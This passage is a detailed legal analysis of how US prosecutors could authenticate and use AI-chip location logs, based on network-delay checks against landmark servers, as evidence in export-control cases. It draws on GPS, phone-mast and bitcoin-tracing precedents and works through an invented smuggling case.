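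In *United States v. Espinal-Almeida* (2012), Judge Thompson, writing for the First Circuit, considered the device and its data separately. A Coast Guard officer had recognised the device's grey front plate and brand, and the serial number an immigration agent had written on a custody form matched the device in court. That was enough to show that it was the device from the boat.

A customs forensic scientist testified about the GPS data. He had analysed only ten to twelve GPS devices but had specific training. He explained how the devices use satellites, how the mapping software plotted the track, and why a device might lose its signal for 16 minutes. He put the error at five to 15 metres. The track also roughly matched photographs from the aircraft. At about 9:25 p.m., the two sources recorded positions for the boat that were a minute and roughly 1.5 km apart.

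The prosecutor never asked the scientist whether the device was working properly. Thompson wrote that the prosecution could have laid a better foundation, but still found the data "adequately, if not extensively, authenticated". The defence had not properly objected at trial, so the appeals court looked only for an obvious error. A chip defendant who raised the same objection at trial might get a stricter review.

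In the other case, a credit union teller hid a GPS tracker in a stack of bills during a robbery in 2011. Police followed its signal and, about twenty minutes later, found Robin Brooks in a stolen van with the tracker. A judge can take judicial notice of a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute, which means accepting it without proof. The trial judge did this for the reliability of GPS in general, but prosecutors still had to show that this particular tracker worked.

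In *United States v. Robin Brooks, Jr* (Gruender, 2013), the Eighth Circuit upheld the use of a tracker's reports as evidence in a robbery case. The prosecution's witness was an account executive at the security company that supplied the tracker. He had no scientific background, but he had worked there for 18 years and demonstrated the tracker dozens of times. Other witnesses had seen the robber and the stolen van along the tracker's route, which supported its accuracy. The court treated the reports as business records because the company routinely stored tracker data on its server.

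Brooks also argued that the reports were testimonial because the company had made them to help the police. The court disagreed, since the company had made them to find a robber and recover money, not to prove a fact at trial. Gruender added that the reports were computer printouts that needed no human analysis, unlike laboratory reports.

Welty finds in *Authentication and GPS Tracking* that most courts accept a witness who knows the system well enough to explain how it works, how it collected the data and what the data mean. Prosecutors will probably need a better-qualified witness for chip location data. Judges are familiar with GPS, but most are unfamiliar with landmark servers, so judicial notice is unlikely. An engineer who runs the servers could explain how the system works, but would need a more complete log than Nvidia's inventory reports provide. The court may also have to decide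 whether the method is reliable enough for expert testimony.

### Certificates for the log

Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let parties authenticate electronic records without calling a witness, by submitting a qualified person's certificate that a system produces accurate results. Joseph explains in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that the certificate follows the same procedure as one for business records, but the record doesn't have to meet the business-record test.

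Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. An investigator can compare the hashes of the original log and the copy, which are short codes derived from each file's contents. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, but a match doesn't show whether anyone changed the original before it was hashed.

Prosecutors could use one certificate to explain how the landmark servers produced the log and another to show that the copy offered in court matches the stored version. They must give the defence notice and a fair chance to challenge both. The certificates address only authenticity, so the defence can still object on other grounds.

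A certificate of accuracy is riskier in a criminal trial than a certificate for a copy. *Melendez-Diaz* lets officials certify that copies are correct, but requires any testimony that prosecutors choose to introduce about a testing device's accuracy to be live if the defendant objects. A defence lawyer could argue that an engineer's certificate written for trial is that kind of testimony. A prosecutor whose case depends on the log would be wise to have the engineer ready to testify.

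### When a person interprets the log

Machine data can become testimonial evidence when someone explains it to a jury. In *Smith v. Arizona*, a 2024 U.S. Supreme Court case, an analyst had tested suspected drugs from a shed where police found Jason Smith, but she left the laboratory before his trial. Prosecutors called a colleague who had taken no part in the testing. He described her tests to the jury from her records, then gave what he called an independent opinion, which matched hers.

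Arizona argued that Longoni had described Rast's work only to explain his own opinion. The Court rejected this argument because her account of the tests supported his opinion only if that account was true. Prosecutors had therefore used her statements for their truth. The Court sent the case back to the state court without deciding whether the statements were testimonial.

Suppose an engineer at a chipmaker studies a location log at a prosecutor's request, writes that "the chip was in Shenzhen", and then leaves the company. Prosecutors probably could not have a colleague repeat that conclusion in court. But the colleague could redo the calculation from the original delays and server positions and testify to the result. That testimony would rest mainly on machine output instead of an absent person's judgment.

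This approach works only if the log is complete enough to analyse again. If the first engineer threw out slow replies or corrected a server's clock by hand, the colleague's analysis would depend on those decisions, and prosecutors might have to call the first engineer to explain them.

Routine engineering notes are less likely to raise a confrontation problem. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested that laboratory records made mainly for quality control or accreditation may not be testimonial, because the test is whether a statement's primary purpose has "a focus on court". Justices Thomas and Gorsuch did not join that part of the opinion. Thomas would ask whether the statement is formal enough to resemble an affidavit, and Gorsuch worried that the primary-purpose test might narrow the right to confrontation.

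Daily location checks under an export rule would probably pass the majority's test because their main purpose would be to find diverted chips. An analyst's report prepared after an arrest looks much more like evidence created for trial.

### Custody of the log and of the key

Prosecutors have to show that nobody altered the log and that the signing key belongs to the chip in the case. Proving one doesn't prove the other, because an unaltered log could describe the wrong chip, and someone could have changed a delay recorded in the right chip's log.

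The chip's signature protects only the data it signed. If the landmark server adds the round-trip time afterwards, someone with access to the log could change it from 30 milliseconds to one without invalidating the signature. If the server were in Hong Kong, that change would make a chip in Kuala Lumpur appear to be within 100 km of Hong Kong. To prevent this, the operator could sign each complete entry and store a second copy that its own staff cannot edit.

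The manufacturer's records should connect the key to a serial number more reliably than a sticker, which someone can swap. A repair can later break that connection if a technician replaces a faulty chip and the server's invoice still lists the old serial number.

A full set of evidence, from factory to trial, might look like this.

| Stage | Records | Who could explain or certify them |
|---|---|---|
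| Chip factory | The chip's public key and serial number | The chipmaker's manufacturing engineer |
| Server assembly | A list matching chips to boards and servers | The server maker's records custodian |
| Sale and export | Invoice, packing list and shipment declaration | The seller's custodian and a government official |
| Repairs | Return and replacement records | The chipmaker's or server maker's service department |
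| Location check | Challenge, signed reply, delay, time and server position | The landmark server's operator |
| Storage | Hashes, backups and a list of who had access | The operator's system administrator |
| Handover to investigators | A copy of the log and a signed receipt | The agent who collected it |
| Trial | Maps and distance calculations | The analyst who made them |

Prosecutors wouldn't need a live witness for every row. They could certify many of the business records, and the defence might agree not to dispute others. One engineer might also be able to explain several stages.

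### When does a gap keep the record out?

A gap in the chain of custody usually affects how much weight the jury gives a record, not whether the judge admits it. Under *Melendez-Diaz*, the prosecution doesn't have to call everyone who handled an item. In *Espinal-Almeida*, the First Circuit asked only whether there was a reasonable likelihood that the evidence was what prosecutors said it was. It also said that prosecutors need testimony about the chain of custody if an item has no unique identifying feature or is easy to alter, as digital logs usually are.

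Suppose three administrators could edit the log for two days before an agent copied it. The judge would probably admit the copy if a backup from the time of the check showed the same entries, though the defence could still ask the jury why nobody had restricted access. If there were no backup, and the delays in the copy differed from those in the server's own records and nobody could explain why, the judge would have a good reason to exclude the copy.

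A missing link between the key and the chip is more serious. If prosecutors can't match the key to any chip the defendant sold, the log shows only that some chip replied from near Hong Kong. The judge should exclude the log as proof that the defendant's chip was there. A missing assembly list might matter less if the factory record and the seller's invoice both give the chip's serial number.

If the operator's normal deletion schedule erased the original log, the best-evidence rule generally allows prosecutors to use a copy or other evidence of its contents. It does not if they destroyed the original in bad faith. Prosecutors may also have only a summary left, without the delay measurements an expert would need to check.

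### If investigators never recover the chip

Prosecutors don't have to bring the chip to court, but its location log is easier to challenge if they don't have the chip. Police recovered the tracker in the Brooks case, and the Coast Guard seized the GPS device in the Espinal-Almeida case, so both courts could compare the data with a physical device and with what witnesses had seen. Prosecutors may be unable to recover a chip that allegedly reached Shenzhen, which would leave the court without a device to compare with the log.

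If agents recover the chip, an examiner can send it a new challenge and check whether its key matches the one in the log. The examiner can also inspect it for tampering and compare its serial number with the factory record. Agents would also have to document custody of the chip, since a defence lawyer could suggest that the examiner tested a different one.

Without the chip, prosecutors need other evidence that the key was in the machine the defendant sold. A signed reply recorded before delivery would help. If the seller had tested the server in Texas and saved the result with the invoice, prosecutors could show that the same key later signed a reply from near Hong Kong. Other chips from the same server could also help if agents recovered them and the assembly records listed the missing chip with them.

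The defence could argue that someone had copied the key or moved the chip into another server. A copied key would undermine the claim that the chip was in China. Moving the chip wouldn't undermine that claim, but it could break the link to the company that bought the original server. Prosecutors could respond with evidence that the key is difficult to copy, and with delivery records and messages about where the server went.

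## Would expert testimony about a chip's location be admitted?

A judge would probably let an expert testify that a chip was within a certain distance of a server, if the log kept the delays used to calculate that distance. A judge would be much less likely to admit testimony that claimed to give the chip's exact address or treated an automated warning as proof of smuggling. Both predictions rest on the general rule for expert testimony and on cases about other technologies (mobile phones, bitcoin tracing and FBI software).

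### What Rule 702 requires

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a qualified expert can give an opinion if the side calling the expert shows that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The rule has included the phrase "more likely than not" since 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, explains that many judges had been leaving these requirements to the jury, as questions of how much weight to give the testimony. The standard is higher than the one for authentication, so a judge could accept a location log as genuine and still exclude the expert who interprets it.

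The judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable, not whether the answer is correct. The Third Circuit wrote, "The expert does not have to be right". It listed the usual factors, largely from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*: whether people can test the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards govern it, and whether the field accepts it. A judge can find a method reliable even if it fails on one factor.

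Judges may not apply the rule evenly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* (2026) describes the business lobby's unsuccessful attempt to get the Supreme Court to stop courts from leaving these questions to juries. Appeals courts usually defer to the trial judge. The D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld the exclusion of an expert in a suit over a Washington hospital and the use of disputed bitcoin evidence in Roman Sterlingov's case. Two trial judges could therefore rule differently on the same chip location system, and an appeals court might uphold both rulings.

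### Applying the factors to chip location

Researchers have tested the general principle that internet delay indicates distance far more than its use on AI chips. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) summarises a decade of studies that found a strong correlation between the two, despite congestion and indirect routes. It says such techniques can locate a machine to within a few hundred metres. An expert couldn't apply that figure to a data centre in Johor without measuring the network there.

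Smugglers have a reason to cheat, so tests on honest users aren't enough. The same paper describes CPV as the first technique to use delay measurements to check a location claim made by someone trying to deceive the system. *Internet Location Verification* (2018), a thesis on such checks, cites an article on CPV in an IEEE engineering journal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites extensive research on locating ordinary devices, including work by Kohls and Diaz on finding the most likely position from several distance estimates. Prosecutors could therefore point to peer-reviewed work on the general method, but to much less on a particular chip system.

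General acceptance is similar. Network researchers accept that delay carries information about distance, and Nvidia's location feature relies on the same principle, as Avellar and Grunewald note. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more secure chips, calls such measurements "typically very imprecise" unless the server is close. It also argues that better physical protection of the identity key would make the results much more trustworthy than they are on today's hardware. A defence lawyer would quote both points. Imprecision alone shouldn't keep the testimony out, though, because a rough measurement can still support a broad conclusion about where a chip is.

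The error rate is the weakest point. If the expert uses the speed of light to calculate the chip's maximum distance from a server, the main risks are a faulty clock, a wrong server position or a compromised key. If the expert estimates the distance from a curve fitted to past network delays, the jury also needs to know how often it puts chips in the wrong place. No published study appears to measure this for AI chips in Southeast Asia. The official note to the 2023 amendment, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* discusses, encourages judges to get an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible.

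An operator could produce that estimate by placing chips in known data centres in Johor, Jakarta and Hong Kong and counting the location errors. CSET suggests that companies try different location methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one, and that trial period would be a good time to run these tests.

No recognised standard yet specifies how many measurements to take, how often to check a server's clock or when to discard a result. CSET compared location methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. BIS could turn those criteria into minimum requirements, and an expert could then testify that the system had met them on the day in question.

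### The lesson from mobile phones

When someone makes a mobile call, the network records which mast the phone used. In *Evans*, a 2012 kidnapping case in Chicago, prosecutors wanted an FBI agent to estimate the area from which the defendant had made certain calls. The agent estimated each mast's reach partly from the positions of neighbouring masts, a method called granulization.

The judge excluded that estimate because many things affect a mast's signal, a phone doesn't always use the nearest mast, and nobody outside law enforcement had examined the method. But she let the agent explain how phone networks work and show the jury which masts the phone had used.

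Four years later the Seventh Circuit upheld the use of phone-mast evidence in *Hill*, a robbery case. The agent had told the jury that a phone's use of a mast did not show exactly where near the mast the phone was, and the court considered that disclaimer essential. It warned that admitting testimony that overstated the method's precision could be a legal error.

A quick reply from a chip sets a firm limit on how far away it can be, which is clearer than any limit from a phone mast record. Using a curve to convert the delay into a smaller circle around the chip's possible location looks more like granulization, since it assumes that the network was behaving normally. A careful prosecutor would have the expert present the wider, speed-of-light limit first, and use the smaller circle only if tests in that region supported it.

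Location evidence from mobile phone masts also has a long history in court. A judge who has admitted it dozens of times may still want a full hearing on evidence that locates a chip using landmark servers.

### The lesson from bitcoin tracing

Sterlingov stood trial for running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed users' bitcoins to obscure where they came from. Prosecutors relied on Reactor, Chainalysis software that groups bitcoin addresses likely to have the same owner. Its best-known technique groups addresses that fund the same payment. Spending from each address requires its private key, so one sender probably controls them all.

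The defence called Reactor "junk science" because it had no known error rate and had not been peer reviewed. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), Judge Randolph Moss agreed that not all of its techniques had been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors. He still admitted the testimony because he found substantial evidence that the software was highly reliable and, if anything, conservative. Its groupings could also be checked against bitcoin's public ledger with "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work".

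Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) explains that the prosecution did not rely on Reactor alone. A jury convicted Sterlingov, who maintains that he used Bitcoin Fog but did not run it. The appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

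The decision helps prosecutors who have no formal error rate for a chip location system, provided they have other evidence that it works. But unlike the public bitcoin ledger, a landmark server's log is private, so an outside expert could check the result only if the operator had kept the full log and handed it over. Even then, the expert would be repeating only the arithmetic, because the chip may have moved or gone offline since the measurement.

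### How often would a warning be right?

At Sterlingov's appeal hearing, a judge questioned a claim that two sets of accounts "likely" had the same user. Someone had logged into them from the same internet address about a minute apart, but the address may have belonged to a service that many people shared. In *Sterlingov Appeal*, L33tz and Baydakova report the judge's objection that "likely" needs a baseline, meaning some idea of how often such a match happens by chance.

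The same objection applies to an expert who says that a flagged chip has "likely" been diverted. Suppose a company has exported 100,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them. A program flags 80 per cent of the diverted chips, and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others because of slow connections, wrong addresses and similar faults. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

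- diverted chips flagged: 1,000 × 0.80 = 800
- other chips flagged: 99,000 × 0.005 = 495
- share of flags that are correct: 800 ÷ (800 + 495) ≈ 62 per cent

BIS would have good reason to investigate all 1,295 chips. A jury could not convict anyone on a flag alone, since 38 per cent of the flags are wrong. An expert who told jurors that the program was "99.5 per cent accurate" would mislead them, because that figure is the share of *undiverted* chips that the program does not flag. Judges are often reluctant to decide a case on a bare statistic, even in a civil case, where 62 per cent might look like just enough to show that a chip was diverted. The flag also would not show who had moved the chip.

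A flagged chip is more likely to have been diverted if investigators already had other reasons to suspect it. If shipping records and payments had already put the probability of diversion at 50 per cent, the same flag would raise it to about 99 per cent (0.80 ÷ 0.805). This calculation assumes that the earlier evidence didn't come from the location system and that the suspicious circumstances don't make a false flag more likely.

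Repeating the check might help less than it seems to, because a badly routed connection will probably cause the same error the next day. If the errors were random, 640 diverted chips and only two or three others would be flagged twice. But if 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged chips had a lasting fault of this kind, about 396 of them would be flagged twice, and the share of correct flags would still be about 62 per cent. An expert should therefore explain what caused the errors as well as how often they occurred.

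### What could the defence inspect?

A defendant who wants to challenge the location evidence will ask to see how the system works. The leading case is *Budziak*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012. FBI agents had used their own version of a file-sharing program to download child abuse images from Max Budziak's computer. He asked to examine the software, arguing that it might have overridden his sharing settings or downloaded only fragments of files, but the trial judge refused.

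The Ninth Circuit held that the refusal was a mistake. Budziak had given specific reasons why the software could matter to his defence, and the judge should not simply have accepted the government's assurance that Budziak would find nothing useful. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the missing material could have changed the outcome.

A chip defendant would need similarly specific reasons to inspect the firmware, such as a known fault or delays that rose suddenly on the day in question. A general wish to search the code for mistakes might not be enough. The FBI controlled the program in *Budziak*, and federal discovery rules cover material in the government's possession or control, but a chipmaker's firmware may fall outside those rules. If it does, the defence would need a subpoena, which the chipmaker could ask the judge to cancel or narrow.

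Sterlingov's lawyers faced this problem with Reactor. When they requested a source-code expert, Chainalysis (2023), which was not a party to the case, proposed a protective order to limit who could see the material and what they could do with it. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that, at the court's urging, the defence received a more detailed account of how the software grouped addresses. TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows*, a strongly critical article from a bitcoin publisher, says the judge did not let the defence see the source code itself.

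A judge in a chip case could look for a compromise on each item.

| Item | Why the defence might want it | Likely objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | To find faults in how the chip signs replies | It contains trade secrets, and attackers could exploit any weakness | One defence expert inspects it under a protective order |
| Server logs | To recalculate distances and look for discarded results | They include other customers' chips | The operator removes customer names but keeps every delay |
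| Landmark server positions | To check for an error that would affect every distance | Smugglers could target or avoid the servers | Only the defence's lawyers and expert see them |
| Signing keys | To check that the right chip replied | Anyone with the private key could impersonate the chip | The defence gets the public key, which can check signatures but not make them |

If an intelligence agency ran one of the servers and its records were classified, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 would let the judge approve a summary instead of the records, as long as the defendant could still defend himself about as well. A summary saying that the server was "in southern China" wouldn't let an expert recalculate the chip's distance from it. If the judge ordered disclosure and the government refused, the judge could exclude the testimony or even dismiss the charges. Prosecutors might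 prefer to use the server's log only as a lead and prove the diversion with shipping records and witnesses.

### Is a chipmaker's engineer a neutral witness?

A chipmaker's engineer would probably know the system better than anyone else, but the chipmaker has an interest in what the engineer says. It may want to show that its location feature works, since customers and regulators rely on it. It may also want to play down the feature's precision, because a company that can see its chips in Shenzhen will have to explain why it kept selling to the reseller that bought them.

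That interest would rarely disqualify the engineer. Elizabeth Bisbee, an expert in Sterlingov's case, worked for Chainalysis's government business. In a robbery case that reached the Second Circuit (2023), the phone-location expert was an analyst at the federal prosecutor's office in New York. The defence can raise such ties in cross-examination, and the jury decides how much they matter.

The engineer should also do the calculation personally. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules found that courts disagree about how to apply *Smith v. Arizona*, but most seem to think it bars an expert from even relying on an absent analyst's testimonial report.

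Finding a witness may be harder for the defence, because many of the people who understand these systems work for companies that their testimony could harm. Sterlingov's lawyers had an expert named Still, who wrote in a 41-page report that Chainalysis's findings were "unverifiable" and that no standards body oversees such companies. Fortune (2024) reports that Mastercard, which owned her employer, withdrew her testimony weeks before the verdict, telling the court that the data she had relied on was "unverifiable and unauditable".

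CSET recommends an independent operator, which would not share the chipmaker's interest in where a chip is found to be. CSET also wants a single body to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales. If the operator did this too, one witness could compare the declared site with the measured location.

The operator would have its own interests, because it would need BIS's approval to stay in business and would want to defend its past results. If it worked closely with BIS, a judge might also treat its files as the government's, which would make them easier for the defence to obtain. Published results from tests in which it did not know the chips' locations would probably add more to its credibility than formal independence would.

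### What if prosecutors use no expert?

Prosecutors might try to offer the system's output through an agent who merely pressed a button. The judiciary has been considering a new Rule 707 to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 in this way. The original draft, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered "machine-generated evidence" but exempted "basic scientific instruments". That draft would probably have covered a chip location result, although prosecutors could have argued that a server that times a signal is a basic scientific instrument.

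Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish that draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. After public comments, the committee rewrote it in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, and would require notice to the other side. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

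The new draft probably covers a program trained to flag suspicious chips, but not a formula that multiplies delay by the speed of light. It might also cover a curve that predicts distance from past delays, because the definition is broad. If an expert testified about the result, Rule 702 would apply instead.

The committee chose not to publish the new draft for comment. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes the symposium it planned for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

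For now, a defence lawyer would argue that the output is in effect an expert opinion and that Rule 702 already applies. A certificate of authenticity under Rule 902(13) would not resolve that objection. The note to the new draft also suggests questions a judge could ask today: whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether someone could reproduce the result from its records.

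## How do the two kinds of evidence compare in one worked case?

In an invented case, the export manager of a Texas reseller signs a BIS licence application on 11 January 2027 to send 64 servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur, which will supposedly keep them in its own data centre. Each server holds eight Nvidia B300 chips, 512 in all. BIS grants the licence. On 1 June the servers fly out of Texas, and the manager's shipment declaration again names the Kuala Lumpur company. A few weeks later an informant tells BIS that the servers are in Shenzhen. The route is similar to the one in the real fraud case in Singapore, where the servers first went from Singapore to Malaysia, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

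Suppose also that the new owner has left the location software running, which a careful smuggler would not do. From 9 June, 448 of the chips, in 56 servers, respond to a landmark server in Hong Kong within 1.5 milliseconds. They must be within 150 km of it, or 225 km if the signal somehow travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. All the land within 225 km is in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The other 64 chips don't respond.

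### The filing alone

With only the licence application and the shipment declaration, prosecutors would have this case:

| What they must prove | What the filing proves | What is missing | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The servers needed a licence | The reseller applied for one | Proof that the crates held what the form listed | The server maker's engineer |
| The reseller exported them | It declared the shipment | Proof that the servers left | The freight forwarder |
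| They went somewhere the licence didn't cover | Nothing | Their real route | A carrier's employee or the informant |
| The manager's statement was false | What the manager wrote, and when | What was true on that date | An employee of the Kuala Lumpur company |
| The manager acted willfully | The manager knew that such servers need a licence | Knowledge of a plan to send them to China | A co-conspirator |

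The reseller's lawyer could accept the application as accurate and argue that the servers went to the destination it listed. But someone who has applied for a licence can hardly claim not to know that one was required, and knowledge of the requirement was the point on which prosecutors lost the riflescope case.

### The location data alone

Now take away the forms and leave prosecutors with the log.

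| What they must prove | What the log proves | What is missing | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The servers needed a licence | The chips' model, through the chipmaker's key records | The legal classification of that model | The chipmaker's engineer |
| The reseller exported them | Nothing | Who sold and shipped them | The server maker's records custodian, then the forwarder |
| They went somewhere no licence covered | 448 chips were near Hong Kong | Proof that nobody had a licence to send them there | A BIS licensing officer |
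| The manager's statement was false | Nothing | A statement | Nobody |
| The manager acted willfully | Nothing | Who planned the move and what they knew | A co-conspirator |

If nobody made a statement, prosecutors cannot prove a false-statement charge, even with a witness. They would have to charge the export itself, starting with 448 chips and no suspect.

They would also need the licensing officer, because a chip near Shenzhen may be there legally. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* has allowed case-by-case review of applications to send certain chips, up to the H200's level, to China. The B300 is more powerful, so the policy doesn't cover it. But if the servers held H200s, the officer would have to check whether anyone had obtained a licence for them.

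### The filing and the log together

| What prosecutors must prove | What both records prove | What is missing | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The servers needed a licence | The form and the key records give the same model | Very little | The engineer, if the defence disputes it |
| The reseller exported them | The declaration covers servers whose invoiced serial numbers match the chips that answered | The route from Texas to Hong Kong | The forwarder |
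| They went somewhere the licence didn't cover | 448 chips were near Hong Kong, and the licence named Kuala Lumpur | The 64 silent chips, and any second licence | The landmark server's operator and a BIS officer |
| The manager's statement was false | The servers were near Hong Kong eight days after the declaration | Whether the plan existed on 1 June | Whoever booked the onward flight |
| The manager acted willfully | The manager knew which destination the licence covered | Whether the manager knew the plan | A co-conspirator |

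The filing contains a claim and identifies the person responsible for it, and the log contradicts that claim. Eight days is very little time to fly servers to Malaysia, clear customs, sell them, fly them out again and plug them in, so someone had almost certainly arranged the second journey before the first one began. But that person may have worked for the Kuala Lumpur company and deceived the manager too. To convict the manager, prosecutors would still need evidence such as a deposit from Shenzhen in the reseller's account before 1 June, or a message about the real buyer.

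If the chips had instead answered quickly from near Singapore until October and from near Hong Kong in November, the log would support the manager's account. Investigators would then suspect the Kuala Lumpur company and look at its autumn sales.

Malaysian records might help with the timing. Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* reports that companies must notify the Malaysian government at least 30 days before exporting such hardware. If the servers passed through Malaysia and reached Hong Kong by 9 June, a timely notice would date from about 10 May or earlier, three weeks before they left Texas. A notice with that date would show that the Kuala Lumpur company never meant to keep them. If the ministry found no notice, Malaysia might be able to prosecute the failure to notify.

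### A signed declaration of location

Suppose the licence also requires a written confirmation every quarter. On 30 June the operations director of the Kuala Lumpur company signs one and sends it to BIS: "All 512 chips are in our data centre in Kuala Lumpur."

Huizenga's amendment to the annual defence bill would accept some confirmations like this in place of timed checks. A US-headquartered company or its subsidiaries would also have to certify that they kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. If BIS relied on the director's confirmation alone and the director lied, BIS would miss the diversion.

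The same lie, though, gives prosecutors their clearest comparison with the log. The January application described future plans, so prosecutors had to prove what someone intended. The June confirmation described where the chips were when the director signed it, and 448 of them responded from near Hong Kong that day. The other 64 did not respond, but that doesn't weaken the charge, because "all 512" is false if even one chip was elsewhere.

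The director could still say that a technician supplied the figure. That excuse would fail if the form also asked how the signatory had checked the figure, and the director had answered, "I counted the servers on 29 June". The confirmation would prove little about the manager in Texas, who might never have seen it. The director is in Malaysia, where US agents can't make an arrest.

### When the log clears the owner

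Now suppose the informant was wrong, and all 512 chips respond to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds. They must be within 500 km of it, or at most 750 km if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Either distance rules out Shenzhen. BIS could drop the inquiry within days, and the company would not have to open its data centre to inspectors.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private high-speed cables to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. Such cables could fool a system that estimates distance from ordinary internet delays, but they can't carry a signal faster than light, so the 750 km limit would still hold.

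Copied keys are a more serious threat. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer for chips in Shenzhen. They propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead, and their method identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly in small tests.

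Until someone tests that method on a larger scale, BIS could ask the company to deliver three randomly chosen chips to the US embassy. If 448 of the 512 chips were in Shenzhen, the chance that all three would be among the 64 still in Malaysia would be about 0.2 per cent.

The location data would show only that the company had not moved the chips. The company could still break the November 2026 rule by renting too much computing power to a Chinese customer.

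The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, sees a similar benefit for exporters in general. It argues that without location checks, BIS must either restrict exports broadly or accept more smuggling. Huizenga's amendment calls for the department to report any changes that would make export rules more flexible for chips with security mechanisms.

### The same evidence in other proceedings

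A criminal trial has the highest standard of proof, and most of the government's other options require less proof. No court has ruled on evidence like this, so the last three columns are predictions.

| Decision | What the government must show | Filing alone | Location data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant for the manager's email | Probable cause: a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Too little, unless the informant is reliable | Too little, until sales records lead to the reseller | Probably enough |
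| BIS civil penalty | A violation more likely than not occurred | Too little | Too little to name the violator | Probably enough, once shipping records show who sent the servers to China |
| Refusal of the next licence | No fixed standard; BIS judges the risk | Enough for questions if the details don't check out | Enough for questions if BIS can link the chips to the applicant | Very probably enough |
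| Entity List | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company threatens US security or foreign policy interests | Too little | Too little without a company's name | Probably enough against the Kuala Lumpur company |
| Civil forfeiture of the chips | Usually, that a link to a crime is more likely than not | Too little | Probably enough, with a search for licences | Probably enough |
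| Criminal trial of the manager | Every element beyond a reasonable doubt | Too little | Too little | Too little without evidence of what the manager knew |

The warrant may be the most valuable of these to prosecutors, because the manager's email is the most likely place to find the missing evidence of knowledge. The log alone would not be enough to get the warrant. A judge needs a reason to think the evidence is in the particular place agents want to search, and the log identifies only a region of southern China.

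BIS can impose a civil penalty without showing what the manager was thinking. If the servers never went to Malaysia, the reseller exported them to China without a licence. If they did, and the Kuala Lumpur company sent them on to China, that company reexported them without a licence. BIS still has to identify which company committed the violation, and a single air waybill might be enough to do that.

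In theory, location data is best suited to civil forfeiture, because the case is against the goods and doesn't require a guilty person. An older law on illegally exported goods may make forfeiture easier by requiring the government to show only probable cause before the owner has to respond. But US agents can't seize the chips in Shenzhen, though they might catch a few that come back to the United States for repair. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about two of the 512 would fail each year.

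### Where location data helps without a trial

Much of the log's value could come before anyone files a charge, because it could help an agency that can't inspect everything decide where to look. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* mentions an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The 512 chips in this case are about 0.1 per cent of that total.

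CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare timed checks with physical inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This result depends on what the researchers assumed about smugglers and costs, and it measures chips found, not convictions.

In the invented case, BIS would most urgently need to know what the reseller plans to ship next. Suppose the reseller has applied to send another 128 servers to the same buyer. BIS could hold the application and ask for delivery receipts from the first order. If it feared an imminent violation, it could temporarily ban the companies from dealing in US exports, though the companies could appeal to an administrative law judge. Even if nobody went to prison, stopping those servers would keep 1,024 more chips out of China, twice as many as the first order contained.

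Many such results from one country could also influence policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its November 2026 rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

Investigators could even use the log to build a criminal case without showing it to a jury. Because of the replies on 9 June, they could search nine days of air cargo records instead of several months' worth. Those records might lead them to a forwarder, and the forwarder to the manager's messages. At trial, prosecutors could rely on the messages and not mention landmark servers. They would still have to give the defence anything in the log that helped the manager, and the defence could challenge a warrant based on faulty location data.

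### Making a later case easier to prove

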